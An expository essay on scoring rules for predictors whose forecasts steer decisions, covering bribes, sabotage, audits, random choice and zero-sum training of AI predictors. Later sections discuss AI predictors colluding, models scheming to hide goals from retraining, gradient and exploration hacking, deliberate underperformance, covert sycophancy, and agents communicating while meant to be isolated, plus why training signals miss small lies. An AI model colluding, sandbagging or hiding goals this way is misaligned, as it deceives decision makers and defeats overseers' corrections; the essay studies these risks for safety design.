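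Bribes from outside the panel are easier to stop in this setting. A construction company that promises a predictor a share of every dollar spent must also pay that share on money the city would have spent anyway. Wüthrich and colleagues show that, with a large enough budget, the bribe costs more than the extra spending is worth, and reports stay exactly honest. This works only if the city would spend something even without a bribe. A company that wants B chosen over A avoids this extra expense because it can promise to pay only if the decision maker chooses B.

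### Predictors that can act on the world

Some predictors can also change an outcome directly. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies payments for such predictors. Wüthrich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a software company whose employee forecasts a late release and then sabotages the project to be proved right. If the employee gave an on-time release a 20% chance, their Brier score, scaled by k, is −0.04k if the release is late and −0.64k if it is on time.

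A bonus of k for an on-time release reverses the ranking. The employee now gets −0.04k if the release is late and 0.36k if it is on time. For any forecast p, an on-time release pays 2pk more than a late one, so the employee never gains from a delay. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so honesty remains optimal. This is a simple illustration, not Shi and colleagues' general rule. The weakness is the cost, because every forecaster who could do damage needs a bonus. Wüthrich and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found that n forecasters may cost up to n times as much as they would if they could not interfere.

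Subtracting a rival's score does not do the same job. With two predictors, the zero-sum Brier score can be written as

k·S_1 = k·[p_2² − p_1² + 2q(p_1 − p_2)].

Once both predictors have reported, only the true probability q can still change. Predictor 1 gains 2k(p_1 − p_2) per unit increase in q if it gave the higher forecast, and gains when q falls if it gave the lower one. The subtraction removes the incentive to make the event predictable, but each predictor still has an incentive to shift q towards its own side of the disagreement.

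A predictor can also create the disagreement on purpose. In the forum commenter's example, it bribes the favourite in an election to withdraw. Suppose the favourite has a 90% chance of winning and the rival predictor reports 0.9. A predictor that secretly pays the bribe and reports 0 scores 0.81k. Under an ordinary Brier score, the bribe would raise its expected score only from −0.09k to 0, so subtracting the rival's score makes the bribe nine times as valuable. Higher stakes increase its value further.

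A rival that foresees the bribe can reduce the predictor's gain but not eliminate it. If the rival reported 0, the predictor would do better to leave the favourite alone and report 0.9. If the bribe costs 0.09k, then in equilibrium the rival reports 0.5 and the predictor pays the bribe about 44% of the time. Whether or not it pays, the predictor expects to earn 0.16k at the rival's expense, net of any bribe.

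The same thing can happen with A and B. While its rival honestly reports 0.5 for A, a predictor can secretly make sure that A will fail and report 0 for it. Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker still takes A, and the saboteur scores 0.25k, which gives it a reason to sabotage even without an outside goal. If each predictor also received a bonus of k for a success, sabotage would lower its expected bonus by 0.5k, more than the 0.25k it gains in score. The bonus has to be added on top of the zero-sum score, since subtracting the rival's bonus would cancel it. It also requires a decision maker that prefers one outcome, so it doesn't work for somebody who only wants to know who will win an election.

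Markets raise the same difficulty. In a 2014 model by Chakraborty and Das, summarised by Wüthrich and colleagues, two participants trade on an event and then vote to decide it. Under a Brier market scoring rule, a trader who has moved the price from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.4k more if the event happens than if it does not, and so may vote for it to happen. Wüthrich and colleagues also describe later work by Freeman and others, in which limiting what each participant can spend on trading helps keep the vote honest. The limit may help because it restricts how far a trader can move the price. Under the Brier rule, a trader who can move the price by at most x can earn at most 2kx more from one outcome than from the other.

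### Giving the predictor a share of the result

A decision maker can also pay a predictor according to how well things turn out. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the predictor recommends an action, the decision maker follows the recommendation, and the payment depends on the prediction and the result. The paper proves that, apart from edge cases, a rule that encourages honest recommendations has to work like selling the predictor shares in the decision maker's utility.

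Such a rule can strictly reward accuracy only about the outcome's expected utility. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would bring back the preference for predictable actions.

In the A/B example, let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0. The decision maker can offer shares at prices that rise steadily from zero, so that a predictor who expects a value of m buys mk shares for k·m²/2. An honest predictor then expects to earn 0.125k from A and 0.02k from B, so it recommends B only if its outside goals favor B over A by more than 0.105k. The simplest version pays c for each success, with no price schedule. Recommending B then lowers the predictor's expected payment by 0.3c, and in general recommending an action whose expected value is lower by d reduces it by c·d.

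This cost is proportional to the gap between the actions, whereas the misreport cost k·d² is almost zero when they are close. A $20 million payment for success would therefore keep the supplier from causing a loss of more than 5 percentage points, while Brier scoring would need stakes of $400 million to do the same. However, the decision maker has to pay the $20 million whenever the action succeeds. Zero-sum scores cost it nothing overall, since the predictors pay each other.

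Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several predictors, none should be able to sell shares short, which means taking a position that pays off if the project does badly. The zero-sum score allows this, because in the formula above the predictor with the lower forecast gains when success becomes less likely, as if it had sold 2k(p_2 − p_1) shares short.

Oesterheld and Hudson have debated online whether zero-sum scoring or an alternative from Oesterheld demands more knowledge of the decision maker's goals. Oesterheld proposed using two predictors with different tasks. One recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to the resulting utility, while the other forecasts that action's consequences and receives an ordinary proper score. Unlike zero-sum scoring, this design keeps the predictors honest when their beliefs differ. Hudson objected that rewarding the first predictor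 requires the decision maker to specify its own utility, and that anyone who could do that correctly could train an AI system to maximise that utility directly.

Oesterheld answered that his method requires less of the decision maker, who only has to rate the one outcome that occurs, after it has occurred. Under zero-sum scoring, the decision maker has to compare whole probability distributions, most of which describe things that will never happen. He thinks people judge single outcomes much better, and worries that predictors would look for distributions that merely appear attractive. Hudson considers it safer for people to see the possible consequences and choose for themselves than to let a utility function choose for them. He later added that rating outcomes after the event gives the predictor a reason to obtain a good rating through bribery or threats. Oesterheld pointed out that a decision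 maker can choose between full distributions under his method too, but granted that zero-sum scoring also works for preferences that do not take the form of expected utility.

Oesterheld and Hudson are partly discussing different kinds of knowledge. Oesterheld's method needs a number for one real outcome, and the predictor's pay depends on that number. Hudson's needs a ranking of many imagined outcomes, but no predictor's pay depends on how satisfied the decision maker turns out to be. For a predictor that can only make forecasts, Oesterheld seems to have the stronger argument about how much the decision maker has to know. Hudson's concern about tampering becomes more serious when the predictor can influence whoever gives the rating.

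Oesterheld's split also limits the damage from outside goals, because the forecaster predicts after the choice is made, so only the recommender's preference can affect it. The two could still make a deal, since the forecaster expects to score 0.09k more if the recommender chooses the predictable B. The recommender loses 0.3c by choosing B. If neither has an outside goal, c must therefore be at least 0.3k to prevent the deal, and setting c equal to k is enough for any pair of actions.

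### Audits and random choices

The remaining designs expose lies about actions that the decision maker is unlikely to take. One is to investigate the forecasts themselves. Chan suggests, for example, that a court could demand a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported an economic figure. He models an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the report r and the true probability p. With a penalty of (F/2)(r − p)², the best report in his linear model of influence is

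p + α(2p − 1)/(F + 2 − 4α).

In the earlier example (p = 0.7, α = 0.25), the penalty lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.733 when F is 2 and to 0.71 when F is 9. No such penalty makes honesty optimal when combined with an accuracy score, so Chan drops the score and pays a fixed salary. The audit is then the only part of the reward that depends on the report, and the best report is the true probability.

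The audit in Chan's model compares the report with the probability that would have held without any influence, which may no longer be the right one once people have seen the forecast. In his second model, extreme forecasts make a close result more likely, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. An honest forecast of 0.9 then lowers the true probability to about 0.64. Chan also acknowledges that his penalty requires knowing the true probability, that a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

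If the auditor can check forecasts for untaken actions, audits make predictors pay for colluding, which zero-sum scoring cannot do. Suppose two predictors each receive a salary and pay a penalty of M times the sum of their squared errors on A and B. They work together to get B chosen. Their cheapest plan is for both to report just under 0.4 for A and for one of them to report 0.4 for B. This costs them 0.02M for the errors on A and 0.04M for the error on B, or 0.06M in total. Under zero-sum scoring, the same pair could get B without losing anything. For a panel of n, the lowest joint cost is 0.09M × n/(n + 1), so a larger coalition pays slightly more in total. A single predictor would pay 0.045M, by reporting 0.35 for both actions.

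Random choice achieves the same effect without an auditor. In the model of Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, the decision maker announces in advance how the forecasts determine the probability of each action. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) writes the expected score as a sum over actions and outcomes, in which each term is

probability of choosing the action × probability of the outcome × score.

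*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) states the remedy, which is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. This division cancels each action's probability in the expected score, so a predictor's expected score is the sum of its expected accuracy scores for all the actions, however likely each one is.

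Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and multiplies the score by about 1.01 in the first case and by 100 in the second. A predictor that reports 0.1 for A expects to lose 0.16k, whether or not the lie makes A the unlikely choice. The predictor also gains nothing from steering the decision maker to a predictable action, so one predictor is enough. Several predictors scored separately this way face the same expected penalties as under the audit, with k in place of M. A lone predictor will lie in favor of B once it values B at about 0.046k, slightly more than 0.045k because the lie raises the chance of B by 98 percentage points instead of 100.

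Scores for rarely chosen actions can be very large. If the decision maker takes B and it succeeds, an honest predictor that gave it a 20% chance loses 64k. If a predictor's losses are capped, the decision maker has to keep k very small, which also makes the penalty for lying small. The decision maker must also know the exact probabilities it uses and carry out a bad choice when chance selects it. In the A/B example, a 1% chance of taking B lowers the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points, but even that chance would be unacceptable if B were catastrophic.

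Boutilier suggests that random choice could restore honesty even when the stake is uncertain, if the probabilities changed gradually with the forecasts and the score punished errors steeply enough. Under the Brier rule, random choice makes lies smaller but more common. Suppose the chance of taking B is 0.5 plus the forecast for B minus the forecast for A, which is 0.2 if the forecasts are honest. A single predictor that values B at v then understates A and overstates B by v/(2k) each. If v is 0.09k, each forecast is off by 4.5 points and the chance of B rises to 0.29. Even a slight interest in B produces some distortion, because the gain from a lie is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to the square of its size.

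### The designs compared

The table compares the designs for two predictors in the A/B example. The second column assumes one interested predictor and an honest rival, except for the share, where the interested predictor makes the recommendation. The last column assumes a binding deal between the two predictors.

| Design | Outside goals tolerated | What the decision maker must know | Cost to the decision maker | Effect on a coalition of both |
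|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum score | Value of B up to 0.09k | Which forecast it prefers | No net payment | Gets B at no cost |
| Zero-sum score with compensation | Any known stake, plus an error of up to 0.09k | Each predictor's stake | Up to the full stake of each predictor | Nothing to gain if the deductions are exact, but any joint interest left over is enough |
| Zero-sum score with a bonus of k for success | Value of B up to 0.39k; also deters sabotage | Which outcome is good | A bonus for each predictor | Loses 0.6k by getting B |
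| Share worth c for success | Value of B up to 0.3c | The value of the actual outcome | The share | Loses 0.3c, less up to 0.09k if the other predictor earns an ordinary score |
| Salary and audit | Value of B up to 0.09M | The true probabilities, at least afterwards | Salaries and investigations | Loses 0.06M |
| Random choice, separate scores | Value of B up to about 0.092k | Its own exact choice probabilities | Occasional bad actions and very large scores | Loses 0.06k |

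Separate scores also bring back arbitrage between predictors with different beliefs, which the arbitrage-free contracts described earlier address only in part.

Combining designs can cover some of these gaps. Suppose a panel of ten uses zero-sum scoring, and each member also receives $2 million if the chosen action succeeds. Steering the decision to an action that is 5 percentage points less likely to succeed then costs the panel $1 million in expected payments, which cancels a joint interest of that size. Zero-sum scoring alone could not do this, however high the stakes. But a lone supplier with the same interest loses only $100,000 in expected payments. If the other members are honest, deterring it still requires Brier stakes of $360 million, compared with $400 million without the success payment.

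## Whether trained AI predictors have goals beyond their score

Which of these designs a decision maker needs depends on its predictors' goals. A supplier's interests are often easy to find out, but an AI model's goals, if it has any, are a by-product of its training. Training on the zero-sum score might itself remove harmful goals, but only if acting on them lowers the model's score during training. The calculations below are new unless the text credits a source.

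### What training penalises

Training can affect a model's preferences only through its reports. In the usual example (0.5 for A, 0.2 for B), a model that values B at more than 0.09k overstates B and loses 0.09k to an honest rival, so training pushes it away from that report. A model that values B at 0.08k reports honestly, because lying would lower its score by more than it values B. It therefore scores the same as a model with no preference, and training leaves the preference in place. But this model lies whenever the better action leads by less than 28 percentage points. If training included no such choices, the model will first act on its preference after training has ended.

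Small lies also produce a weak training signal, because scores are noisy. A model that overstates B by d loses k·d² on average when the decision maker takes B, but the result of a single forecast varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2k·d·√(q(1 − q)), where q is the true probability. For the average loss to reach twice its standard error, the model has to tell about

16·q(1 − q)/d²

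lies that an outcome then tests. With q = 0.2, that is about 28 lies of 30 percentage points, or about 1,000 lies of 5 points. If the occasion for the lie comes up once in a thousand training questions, it takes about 28,000 questions in the first case and a million in the second. Training does not run significance tests, so these figures are only a guide to how much noise it has to average out.

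The stakes k do not appear in the formula because larger stakes multiply the noise along with the loss. A designer can deter a human expert from lying by putting more money at stake, but multiplying every training score by ten does not make a model's small lies easier to detect. More training questions do make them easier to detect, especially questions where the two actions are close.

Training on a score does not remove a preference that only decides between options with equal scores, such as a preference between two self-fulfilling forecasts, because the preference never lowers the score. Hudson and Johannes Treutlein made the general point in a 2023 forum post about whether a model would try to influence the questions it faces later: "the absence of incentives is not the incentive for absence". Zero-sum scoring gives the model no reason either to exert this influence or to avoid it, and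 they warn that the resulting influence could still be dangerous.

Unscored forecasts raise a similar problem. If a model values the score itself and knows a question will never be scored, its report can't affect its score, so even a slight preference about the outcome can decide what it reports. A model that has simply learned to forecast accurately may keep doing so, though its training scores can be identical to the first model's.

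### The dispute about leftover goals

In the same post, Hudson and Treutlein warn that the competition works only if both models learn the goal they were trained on. Otherwise the models may compromise and cooperate towards some other goal. Hudson and Treutlein consider this much less likely under zero-sum training. They think it requires models that plan far ahead and behave well in training to protect a goal they can pursue later. Since a zero-sum predictor gains nothing by changing which questions it will face, training gives it little reason to develop long-range plans.

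They also appeal to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which describes prediction as the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of. Inner alignment means getting a trained system to pursue the objective used to train it, and the paper argues that this is easier for prediction because prediction is a very simple objective to learn.

A commenter on the post replied that if training works well, the models cannot collude on average during training. They could collude only rarely, or in a burst that training would then eliminate. For poor behaviour to persist, a model would have to interfere with its own training. It might act so that the training updates preserve its goal ("gradient hacking"), or never try the behaviour that training would reward ("exploration hacking"). The commenter allowed that ordinary training failures could also let poor behaviour persist.

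This reply is persuasive about behaviour that lowers a model's score. But two zero-sum predictors average zero whether or not they collude, so their average score does not reveal collusion. The incentive that could break up the collusion is the 0.09k that one predictor would gain by telling the truth about A, but training can reward this only after a predictor has tried it.

Suppose both models understate action A, reporting 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and the decision maker always takes the better-looking action. If one model raises its report for A to 0.12, the decision maker still takes B and neither score changes. Only a report above 0.2 would change the decision. Training that adjusts a model in small steps therefore gets no signal about A, and the false reports can persist. This doesn't require a hidden goal, since two models that understated A by accident would also get no signal to correct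 it. The proof of Hudson's theorem rules out such reports because it covers every possible change a predictor could make, including large ones.

The decision maker could supply the missing signal by choosing at random, but the same commenter pointed out that this works only if training samples the unlikely actions reasonably often, so a probability like 10⁻⁴⁰ is useless. Hudson agreed that a model might learn in training that predicting disaster from an action stops the decision maker from taking it. He also found it somewhat more plausible than the commenter did that training would produce a system that deliberately maximises its training score, or something close to it. A system that is only close to this could have a small preference about outcomes, which his theorem does not cover.

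In another comment, Hudson describes how longer training could make matters worse. Developers now deploy models that know a good deal about their own situation, then look for failures and retrain the models. He expects a model that enters this cycle with a wrong goal to quickly become a schemer, one that hides its goal so that retraining does not remove it.

### What zero-sum training did in a toy environment

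Hudson tested zero-sum training on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. The decision maker had randomly generated preferences and judged each action by its most favourable forecast. It then chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely to be picked. Hudson made each training update account for how the forecast changed the decision, so that an ordinary accuracy score would reward manipulation.

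He compared two versions of the zero-sum score. In the "exact" version, a model was scored against a detached copy that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, and trained each against the other.

In the first experiment, both versions steadily improved the accuracy of forecasts, both for the actions taken and across all actions. Models trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions taken, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's utility levelled off when this happened, but kept rising under zero-sum training.

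The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a third treatment, in which the training updates ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. The exact version performed about as well as the third treatment. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the decision maker more utility.

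A short derivation explains why the exact version matched the third treatment. The expected score of the copy being trained is a sum over actions, in which each term is

probability of taking the action × (own accuracy score − other copy's accuracy score).

Changing a forecast alters both the probability that the decision maker takes an action and the difference between the two copies' scores. The change in probability is multiplied by that difference, which is zero when the copies agree. Only the effect on accuracy then remains, so the model learns as if its forecasts could not influence the decision. With dropout, the scores usually differ, and the copy with the more accurate forecast for an action gains if the decision maker takes it. Hudson speculates that the dropout version did better because the decision maker took a wider range of actions during training.

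If the decision maker randomly takes A 1% of the time, training corrects the stuck pair's forecasts for A, but only a hundredth as fast as if A were always taken. Hudson also tried a version in which only actions with above-median expected utility could be chosen, and saw no major change. The same network forecasts every action, so what it learns about the actions taken may carry over to the others. The results also held when he averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, sampled more than two forecasts or first trained the models on historical data.

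Hudson trained these predictors only to predict outcomes, so none had an outside goal. The experiments show that zero-sum training can prevent and undo the manipulation that an accuracy score causes, but they provide no evidence about predictors with outside goals. One could test such predictors by training a model with a bonus for getting a particular action chosen, then withdrawing the bonus and switching to the zero-sum score. The calculations above suggest that the forecasts would recover quickly where the favoured action was much worse than the alternative, and slowly where it was nearly as good. No one appears to have run this test yet.

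### Whether language models prefer some outcomes

A language model comes to forecasting with much more behind it than a small network trained on one task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², chosen so that the model's probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

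Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest ones gave circular answers (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

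The models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, even across model families, which is the more worrying result for panels of predictors. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this. If preferences converge in this way, buying the second predictor from another developer protects less against shared preferences than it seems to.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and required them to carry out their choices. The models avoided tedious work and preferred tasks that called for the kind of text they write when left to themselves. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and training objectives did not explain many of the models' preferences.

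Wang and colleagues also found that the models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help, which they call covert sycophancy. A forecaster with this trait might play down bad news. Suppose it gains g for each unit by which it raises the reported probability of a good outcome. Under the Brier rule it then overstates that probability by g/(2k) and loses g²/(4k) in score. Zero-sum training should discourage this error, unlike a preference that only breaks ties, because the error affects the forecaster's score whenever the decision maker takes the action. However, the experiments tested which tasks the models chose, and a model that avoids an awkward question may still answer it honestly when it has to.

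### Whether those preferences guide behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, and other researchers dispute how well these reflect a model's goals. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) points out that people's choices often differ from their stated preferences, and predicts the same for models trained on human writing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the field's shift from survey questions towards observing what models choose in detailed scenarios.

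Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models write better when the result would benefit a cause they prefer. They first measured seven models' preferences among political policies and among lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, supposedly for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated cause if the model's entry won. Each comparison paired a cause the model ranked high with one it ranked low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the cause.

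| What differed between the two entries | Entry expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The cause that winning would fund | The one written for the preferred cause | 51.2% |
| Whether the prompt urged the model to do its best | The one urged on | 76.8% |
| Whether the prompt called the model "world-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Whether winning would fund something harmful or had no stated consequence | The one with no stated consequence | 59.5% |

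The preferred cause made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the model on helped in 25 of them. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that a model will act on them elsewhere.

This is good evidence against large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred cause runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. If differences in quality are roughly normally distributed, the upper end corresponds to an effect about an eighth as large as the effect of urging the model on. A much smaller effect could still influence a forecaster's choice between two reports with the same expected score.

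The harmful causes had an effect about a third as large as urging the model to do well. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and removed outright refusals before the comparison. The remaining entries were still worse, which looks like deliberate underperformance. A forecaster that did this might give a false forecast for an action because it disapproved of the decision likely to be made.

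Forecasting for a decision maker is also more like giving advice than entering a writing competition, because a predictor can steer the decision by changing what its forecast says, which takes no extra effort. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and others found that models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences therefore seem to matter in advice, the area closer to forecasting.

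*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) argues that the preferences these tests measure may belong to the persona a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant, rather than to the model itself. Its experiments used the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks the models would choose. If preferences depend on the persona, two copies of a model might have different preferences when one is told to act as a neutral forecaster and the other keeps its usual role.

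None of these studies involved forecasts that somebody would act on. They also don't measure the value of an outcome relative to the score, which the earlier thresholds depend on. The method that Mazeika and colleagues use to compare goods could in principle measure it. They fit a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each good, then find the amounts that a model values equally. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A researcher could include points of forecasting score among the goods.

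A model's stated preferences may not carry over to its behaviour, so the researcher would then have to look at its forecasts. The researcher could ask the model for conditional forecasts about two aid programmes, swap the countries that benefit while keeping the evidence equally strong, and see whether the forecasts shift in favour of the model's preferred country.

### Regard for other models

How much a predictor values its rival's success matters most when the two are copies of one model. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. Models also moderately tended to prefer outcomes in which similar AIs were replicated, although Mazeika and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. A predictor with that preference might put a positive weight on a close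 copy's success.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word-association tests to measure how much models favour themselves, and reports a strong preference. The effect of this preference on a panel of predictors would depend on what a model treats as itself. If the preference attaches to the model's name, two copies of the same model may each care about the other's score, but a predictor would keep its full incentive to beat a rival from another company.

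However, such associations may not affect decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when selecting candidates for them.

Questionnaires about sharing and fairness have a similar weakness. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 24 different preference profiles through their instructions, then compared their answers to standard questionnaires with their play in strategic games. The answers did not consistently explain the play. Estimates based on the games themselves, which accounted for both the models' preferences and their decision errors, predicted new choices better and were still useful in other games. Watching a predictor compete is therefore a better way to learn how it regards its rivals than giving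 it a questionnaire. None of these studies measured how much a model values another model's forecasting score.

### Collusion between systems told to compete

Much of the research on collusion between algorithms concerns pricing, where two sellers can both earn more by keeping prices high. Two predictors with zero-sum scores can't both raise their scores, so the pricing results are relevant mainly to predictors that also share a preference about the outcome.

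Algorithms can come to collude without communication or intent. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces this to how simple learning algorithms estimate the reward from each action. If they rarely explore, a mistaken estimate can last a long time. The mistakes of two such algorithms are correlated, so they often cooperate or defect together. The effect disappears if the algorithms explore carefully or calculate the rewards they would have received from the actions they did not take.

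Two predictors that both understate A have a similar problem. Their errors match, and neither learns what an honest report about A would have earned unless something makes it try one. Hudson's toy environment avoided this because the decision maker chose at random and each update accounted for the likely effects on the decision maker's choice. Training predictors with a decision maker that always took the best-looking action would remove that protection.

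Collusion that algorithms learn in one setting can be fragile, because their strategies may be fitted too closely to the opponents they trained with. Retraining one predictor separately, or replacing it from time to time, might therefore disrupt a pattern that two models learned together. These measures would be less effective against models that already had the same preferences and could work out the pattern on their own.

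Predictors also need patience to keep a deal that nobody can enforce. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fit a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Such a curve gives more weight to the distant future than the constant discount factor in the earlier calculation, so it would make a long-running deal easier to sustain. The choices were hypothetical and concerned money, so they are weak evidence about how a predictor would treat future rounds of forecasting.

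METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. But *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* stresses that the agents were not trying to keep this secret from humans.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* also argues that current training methods could probably teach models a general rule against collusion, though this would also make models refuse some useful work. As an example of collusion, a monitor that discovers something unflattering about an agent can cooperate with the agent by staying quiet, or with the person the monitor works for by reporting it. Staying quiet is collusion against that person, but reporting is not collusion against the agent if the monitor tells the agent that it is reporting.

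Such a rule would itself be a helpful goal beyond the score. Zero-sum scoring does not penalise a coalition of the whole panel, so the predictors' reluctance to join could be the only thing that prevents one. Developers would have to train that reluctance separately.
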